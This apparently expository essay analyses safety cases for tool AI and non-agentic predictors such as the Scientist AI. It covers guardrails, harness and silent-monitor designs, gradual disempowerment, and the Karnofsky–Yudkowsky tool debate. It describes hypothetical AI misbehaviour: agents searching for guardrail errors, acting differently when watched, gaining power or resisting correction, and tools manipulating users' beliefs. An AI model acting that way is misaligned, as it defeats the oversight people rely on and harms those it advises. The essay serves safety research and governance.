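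The argument is easier to disprove than to prove. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors within a narrow loss band, and finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small. They could also test whether features visible to training, such as gradients, predict which networks are dangerous, in which case C_bad might be large. A search that found no dangerous predictors would be encouraging, but the paper acknowledges that it could not certify the predictor as safe.

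### What the safety case excludes

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The case covers only the risk that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. It excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computation, unless they form the coordinated pattern described above.

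It also excludes misuse. An honest predictor could give accurate help to someone planning an attack, and Fornasiere and colleagues expect developers will have to restrict access. For a public version, they suggest banning questions about how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. This exclusion matters a great deal by Bengio's own estimate, since he told 80,000 Hours that a small group using AI to concentrate power is probably a more likely outcome than losing control of AI. The paper also sets aside malicious queries, and cases where someone designed the data or the prior so that even an honest posterior leads to harm.

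The case also doesn't cover agents built on the predictor. A simple program can turn a predictor into an agent by querying it for the action most likely to achieve a goal, then taking that action. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the Scientist AI programme, argues that the guarantee holds only while nobody adds such a program, and that ensuring nobody does is a matter of governance.

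The small-target argument also fails if an agent searches for the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000. An agent that tried 100,000 harmful variations would find about ten that passed, even though the guardrail's errors were as scattered as before. Bengio said in the interview that a guardrail facing a fully adversarial agent is "hopeless", because there will always be some way past it. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together, so that the agent avoids actions for which the guardrail's estimates are unreliable. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends surrounding the predictor with independent verification and operational controls.

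The guarantee applies to a single predictor. Each guardrail compares releasing one answer with withholding it while everything else stays the same. Two companies' predictors could each release half of a dangerous set of instructions because each guardrail estimates that its own half adds almost nothing to the risk. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether predictors that are safe on their own remain safe when they interact.

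## Which property the safety case for tool AI needs

A *safety case* is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It has to specify the harm it addresses, because evidence that a system won't cause one harm may not show that it won't cause another. For example, Bengio and colleagues' 2026 argument does not cover a bank run that one bad forecast can start. Since 2012, writers on tool AI have had different harms in mind and have relied on different properties to prevent them.

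### What advocates and critics claimed

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post reprinting Karnofsky's discussion of tools, distinguishes a tool from an agent by one step. Both calculate, from a fixed set of data, which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then takes that action, while a tool shows the user the calculation, including the likely results along the way and how other actions would score.

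The safety case needs both reasons. *Tools versus agents* gives a hypothetical example in which a user asks a tool to prevent human suffering, and the tool offers two plans: killing everyone, or curing all diseases and making everyone young. A tool with no incentive to deceive could list both, and only the user's judgement would rule out the first.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky was criticising, replied in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that people often can't check a plan. If a tool reports that a DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to confirm even how the protein will fold. Designers might therefore score each plan partly on how well the user understands it. But that creates a path from the explanation through the user's beliefs to the score, and so a possible control incentive on those beliefs.

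Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool replies that the patient will certainly die of it soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky therefore doubted both of Karnofsky's reasons. He also admitted that he had made little progress in stating precisely what people gain by routing an AI's plans through a human.

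Another argument starts from the tasks people give to AI systems. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with a wide range of final goals would find the same subgoals useful, such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) replies that Bostrom's argument applies only to goals of indefinite scope and duration. Google's translation system has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating, and a more intelligent version would not need a wider one. Pursuing long-term subgoals would waste resources on a task like that.

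A task with a narrow subject can still be unbounded. Drexler recalls AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that a system could pursue the best possible game of chess by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. To be bounded, the task must also end, as when the system has to choose a move within a minute on the computer it already has. Drexler's argument then uses the weaker property, that the system has no incentive to control things like money, computing power and its own survival.

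Earlier work on oracles relied on something closer to the stronger property. Karnofsky complained that a 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that an oracle is an agent trapped in a box. People who confine such an oracle assume that its incentives are dangerous and try to limit its effects instead.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) combine the two approaches in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They describe three "pillars" of agency: intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, the range of actions open to the system. They claim an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers they discuss, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Removing goal-directedness roughly corresponds to the weaker property, and restricting affordances limits the system's effects. Their Scientist AI has no goals by design and can only output probabilities.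 They think one of these measures should be enough, but they use both in case one fails.

Fornasiere and colleagues add that an intelligent system with vast affordances but no goals has no reason to use them in any particular direction. That is true, but the system's effects can still have a direction. For example, ChatGPT had no reason to make podcast guests say "delve", but more of them began to say it.

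### Gaining power, or breaking something by accident

To gain power or resist correction, a system has to take many steps in the same direction while people try to stop it. This is unlikely unless something selects the steps for their results, so the weaker property, having no incentive to control a variable, largely prevents it. A translation system whose score depends only on the current sentence gains nothing by disabling its off-switch, because its output cannot affect its score through the switch.

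The property has to hold for everything that could serve as a means to power, including the beliefs of the people in charge. It also has to hold for the trained system, not just for its stated objective. The CoinRun agent, for example, kept running to the end of the level even when that no longer served its stated objective.

A system can cause an accident without having any incentive to. Suppose an old bridge can safely carry 200 heavy vehicles a day and now carries 150. A route planner finds that the bridge saves lorry drivers four minutes, and sends 80 more of them across it each day. The planner has no incentive to wear the bridge out, because its score depends on journey times and not on the state of the bridge, but it has still raised the daily load to 230, which is above the safe limit.

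The stronger property would protect the bridge if the threshold were based on how much extra traffic the bridge can take, so that the planner could add at most 50 heavy vehicles a day. A threshold of 100 would sound modest but wouldn't protect the bridge. Somebody therefore has to know that limit, which may not be in the planner's objective or its training data.

### A user who acts on the answer

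The weaker property can rule out answers that a system chose in order to mislead, but not answers that are simply wrong. If a medical tool is wrong once in 100 answers and doctors catch nine errors in ten, people will still act on about 1,000 wrong answers in every million. If the doctors cannot check the answers, that number rises to 10,000. Karnofsky's human reviewer therefore helps most with questions that people could nearly have answered themselves, and least with those where they most want a superhuman tool.

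An answer can also be dangerous because it is correct. Bengio and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that people could use a Scientist AI to design bioweapons or write propaganda to sway an election. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the writer Gwern, likewise notes that people can misuse even a safe tool in a secure box. An honest, disinterested predictor may be more useful to an attacker than a scheming one. A strict limit on the tool's effects would prevent this harm, but only by withholding answers that may also have legitimate uses, since the same chemistry is often useful to both a poisoner and a toxicologist.

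### Many tools at once

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control without any AI system trying to take it. They observe that economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think it also happens because these systems need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy.

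If AI does more of the work, that dependence weakens. Firms that keep close human oversight may lose out to firms that don't. Workers have less income to spend and less leverage when they strike, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in one area make the others harder to defend, because companies that gain economic power can use it to influence laws and public opinion. They conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this.

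The weaker property, having no incentive, does not help, because the argument never relies on a system having an incentive to disempower anyone. A bookkeeping tool gains nothing when the bookkeeper loses influence over the economy. The stronger property, having no effect, doesn't help either if designers apply it to one tool at a time. If 10,000 different tools each reduced labour's share of national income by 0.004 percentage points, no sensible test would find a large effect from any one of them, but together they would reduce the share from 60% to 20%.

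*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many systems, rather than by a single agent or defining event.

It is unclear how likely this is. Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives rather than measurements, and the stable labour share they cite is evidence about the past. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Drexler expected less pressure to hand over control. Speed matters in steering a car or trading shares, but strategy depends more on the quality of decisions, and an AI system that could make excellent decisions could instead suggest excellent options for people to choose from. Drexler therefore thought senior decision makers would keep their authority.

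Kulveit and colleagues could still be right even if chief executives keep making every strategic decision. A chief executive can do that while replacing most of the staff, who then lose their bargaining power.

### A tool inside an agent

Karnofsky hoped that tools would be the default form of advanced AI, reasoning that most software displays its results and lets the user decide. Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without the user's approval, as a car's does when it changes the fuel mix. Gwern added an economic argument, which *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* summarises as a prediction that AIs limited to computing things for humans will be less intelligent and less efficient. In 2026, *AI Safety* described the field as moving from chatbots that answer questions to agents that pursue goals.

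Adding a simple program to a predictor with no control incentive can create a system that has one. Suppose an honest predictor has learned from fixed records how often readers click. For the readers in Case A, it estimates 0.5 for the plain post and 0.7 for the heated one. If a one-line program then shows whichever post has the higher estimate, every reader ends up at X = 1. The predictor is unchanged and still has no control incentive on opinion, because its training score never depended on what later readers would do. But the predictor and the program together get 0.7 clicks if opinions shift and 0.4 if they don't, so the combined system does have a control incentive on opinion.

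A person who follows every suggestion can play the same part as the program. According to Drexler, an advisory system that developers optimise for outcomes has an incentive to manipulate its clients' decisions, but one that they optimise for describing the results of each option need not. Hudson's hospital example shows that the incentive can return if developers check only the forecasts for the option the client chose. Drexler also warns that competition may favour systems whose messages are "perversely appealing".

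The predictor's lack of incentive is still useful inside an agent. The program's owner can use the predictor to forecast opinions after the heated post, and it will output 1. A rule could then reject the post. If the predictor itself had an incentive to get clicks, nobody could rely on its forecast. So the weaker property makes a safeguard possible, but someone has to build it.

The table compares the five harms.

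| Harm | Is it enough that the tool has no control incentive? | Is it enough that the tool has no large effect? | What else a safety case needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system works to gain power or resist correction | Nearly | Yes, if the limit covers every route to power | Evidence that training did not produce other goals |
| The system damages something fragile by accident | No | Yes, if the threshold is low enough for the fragile thing | Knowledge of how much change it can withstand |
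| A user acts on a mistaken or dangerous answer | No, except for deliberate deception | Yes, but much useful help would go too | Users who can check answers, and limits on access |
| Many tools together reduce human influence | No | No, if the limit applies to each tool separately | A measure of the combined effect |
| Someone builds the tool into an agent | No | Only if the limit applies to the whole agent | A new safety case for the whole agent |

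### Useful tools must have effects

A cautious regulator who required every tool to have the stronger property, having no effect on a variable, would rule out useful tools, because people build tools to change things. If a tool finds a drug that prevents 100,000 deaths a year, it has an enormous effect on deaths compared with giving no answer. People wanted the tool for that effect, and a limit that ruled out a change of that size would also rule out the drug.

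A side effect's position in a causal diagram doesn't show whether a tool AI should prevent it. Requiring the tool to change only its target variable would be too strict, because a cure also changes hospital budgets, pension costs and the age of the population, and nobody would withhold it for those reasons. Exempting everything that follows from the cure would permit too much. If the drug is an antibiotic and doctors prescribe it too freely, bacteria will become resistant to it, and that resistance is as much a side effect of curing people as rising pension costs are.

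Drexler discusses a related worry about telling an AI system to cure cancer. Nate Soares had pointed out that this instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources, covering the countryside with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people for experiments. These plans are bad because of their effects on things other than cancer. Drexler answers that nobody needs to give the whole task to one system. Medical research already consists of many jobs, such as choosing projects, running experiments and treating patients, and the law requires human oversight of several of them. AI tools could do each job and also describe each proposal's likely consequences for people.

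The effect on cancer could then be as large as before, but it would result from a series of decisions by people with the authority to make them. This suggests a more reasonable demand than having no large effect.

### Effects the user chose and understood

A designer could require that a tool have *no large effects beyond those its user chose and understood*. This requirement would allow the cure, and also its consequences for pensions if the health service knew of them. It would rule out the kidnappings, as well as a recommender that changes the views of someone who only wanted to be entertained.

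Requiring users to understand the tool's advice is least effective when the advice is hard to understand. A doctor can follow the reasons for changing a dose, but perhaps not the reasons for choosing an unfamiliar protein. Making understanding part of the tool's objective is risky for the reason Yudkowsky gave. It is safer to measure understanding separately and keep the result out of training. Before acting, users could write down what they expect to happen, and an evaluator could compare their expectations with the tool's forecast and later with what actually happened.

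The people affected are often not the users. The lorry drivers chose the quicker route and understood it, but the bridge belongs to someone else. In such cases, approval has to come from a body that represents the people affected, such as the highway authority. Misuse is a harder exception, because a poisoner also chooses and understands the effect. Gradual disempowerment can also pass the test at every step, because each firm that replaces its bookkeepers knows what it is doing, even though no firm chooses the combined effect of all these decisions.

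### No incentive, stable variables and limited reach

Alternatively, the safety case could keep the weaker property, that the tool has no control incentive on the variables its outputs might affect, and also show that those variables are stable and that the outputs can affect little else. The route planner would qualify if engineers had inspected the bridges on its routes and the software could not send lorries over any others.

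The parts of the safety case make up for each other's weaknesses. If the system has no incentive to control a variable, its objective doesn't reward searching for the one action that would disrupt it. Stability protects variables from accidental effects, and limiting what the system can affect leaves fewer variables to test. But the safety case still depends on correctly listing the variables the system can affect. Impact penalties were an attempt to avoid needing such a list.

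The two approaches call for different evidence, and much of it has to come from outside the company that built the tool.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Users understood the main effects | Their written expectations, compared with forecasts and outcomes | The organisation using the tool, with an independent evaluator |
| People outside the transaction accept the effects on them | Notice of those effects and a decision by a responsible body | Regulators and local authorities |
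| The tool has no control incentive | The training objective, the data, the rules for choosing between versions, and tests for unintended goals | The developer, with auditors who can inspect the records |
| Exposed variables are stable | Trials in which the tool pursues its ordinary task and researchers watch the variable | Specialists in the variable, with access to the deployed tool |
| Outputs have limited reach | Permissions, network restrictions, logs and attempts to get round them | Whoever operates the tool, with outside security testers |

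Evidence of stability is the most likely to be missing. Developers seldom know enough about bridges or depression to gather it, and the specialists who do seldom have access to the tool. Outsiders can sometimes run a study without the developer's permission, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues did with a browser extension, but they measured clicks, which respond within seconds. A trial of political opinion might take years, and the developer will have replaced the model by then.

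Limits on reach also work better for some outputs than for others. An operator can prevent a tool from opening a network connection, but nobody can control which depositors read a forecast once a newspaper has printed it. The safety of a tool that advises the public therefore depends heavily on how stable the public's response is, and the bank example shows that it can be very unstable.

### Safeguards around a predictor

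Two proposals from 2026 combine a predictor that has no incentive to influence outcomes with controls on how its outputs are used. One is the Scientist AI with its guardrail. Bengio and colleagues say that choosing which harm the guardrail should prevent is an important and very difficult normative question. A description of harm good enough to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Bengio and colleagues say the description need not be perfect for their purposes, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis, and nothing trains the predictor to get round it. This argument fails if an agent behind the guardrail is searching for actions that pass.

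*AI Safety* deals with the agent more directly. In its design, people set the goals, the limits of the system's authority, the harms to avoid, the acceptable level of risk and the decisions that need approval. A scaffold then makes plans. A layer of software called the *harness* controls the agent's tools, permissions and network connections, and collects evidence about each important action before it goes ahead. If the agent plans to install a security patch, the predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or open a new weakness. Separate checks confirm that the agent has permission and that it has found the right machine. The harness can allow the action, request a new plan or refer the decision to a person.

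A capable agent may behave differently when it notices that someone is watching, so the design also includes a silent monitor. The monitor receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel and reports to someone outside the system.

The most useful idea here for tool AI is that the boundary of the system under assessment can change. A predictor may be the whole system in one safety case, but when somebody adds a scaffold and tools, the combination becomes the system and needs its own safety case. This is the right response to the one-line program in Case A, where an assessment of the predictor alone would have found no control incentive on opinion.

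*AI Safety* presents an architecture but reports no test of it. Bengio and colleagues list safety cases for agents built on their predictor as future work. For now, the argument about the predictor's incentives is much more developed than the argument about the agents that might use it.

Neither design does much about gradual disempowerment. Bengio and colleagues' examples of harm include the concentration of resources in a single actor, but people could lose influence without any one actor gaining it. The guardrail also checks one tool's answers at a time. If a dozen other tools would give a firm the same advice about replacing its staff, blocking that advice in one tool changes almost nothing, so every tool's guardrail can allow it.

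*AI Safety* argues that no single organisation or country can observe enough systems to identify every emerging risk. It proposes that countries pool evidence from deployed systems, mainly about failures and near misses, in a common format. Pooled records could also show how many decisions people were handing over to AI tools and how quickly, which no developer could learn from its own tool alone. Governments would be responsible for acting on that information. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* also leaves much of the work to governments, which would manage how AI enters society and make sure that people can still meet their needs.
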